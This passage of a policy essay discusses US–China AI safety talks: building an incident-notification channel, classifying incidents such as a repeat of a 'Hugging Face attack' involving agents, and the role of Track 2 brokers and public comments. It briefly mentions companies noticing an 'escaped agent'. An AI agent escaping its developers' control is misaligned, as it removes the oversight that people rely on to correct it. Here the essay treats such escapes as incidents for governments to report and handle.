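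The incident channel needs similar work. Sun told Lim and Kok that it would require named contacts, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergencies. Classification is the hard part. If the Hugging Face attack happened again, the agents and the developer would be American, and perhaps no Chinese computer would be affected. A safety researcher might still want Washington to alert Beijing, because Chinese laboratories could face the same failure the next week, while a security official might object that the warning would expose a weakness in an American system.

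Former officials and researchers from both countries could work through a dozen such cases before a government has to decide a real one under time pressure. They could also disagree openly about distillation, which Washington might want to count as an incident and Beijing almost certainly would not. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have written scenarios like this for years. It would help to include people from companies, since they are likely to notice an escaped agent before Bessent's office or He's does.

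Kimmel goes further, proposing that the US government ask for public comments, as it did after the May summit for the Board of Trade, a new body for tariff reductions. He suggests asking which safety efforts would suffer without the other government and which industry practices both could endorse. In the United States, this would take little effort and would let brokers give advice without private access to officials. Public comments would be less useful in China, where an organization like Concordia AI can probably say more to an official in a committee than in a published letter.

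Brokers also remain useful as a backup if the official talks stop. The next meeting between Trump and Xi was due in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts still unfinished, and a quarrel over soybeans or chips could easily end the AI talks. Unofficial meetings continued through the last gap between official ones. For that to happen again, their organizers need to keep some distance from the government channel even while helping it, because a Track 2 dialogue that officials treat as a branch of the trade talks is likely to be suspended with them.

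Some brokers will probably lose part of their role. An organization that mainly offers introductions will be less useful once ministries can contact each other directly, and a Chinese scholar with permission for one trip abroad may prefer to join the official delegation. Officials may also discourage private meetings that could confuse the message. But the 2026 dialogue is run by trade negotiators who have many other issues to settle, and they will need specialists to explain how to recognize a dangerous model. Brokers who can supply a tested definition or a detailed emergency procedure should have more to do than before.
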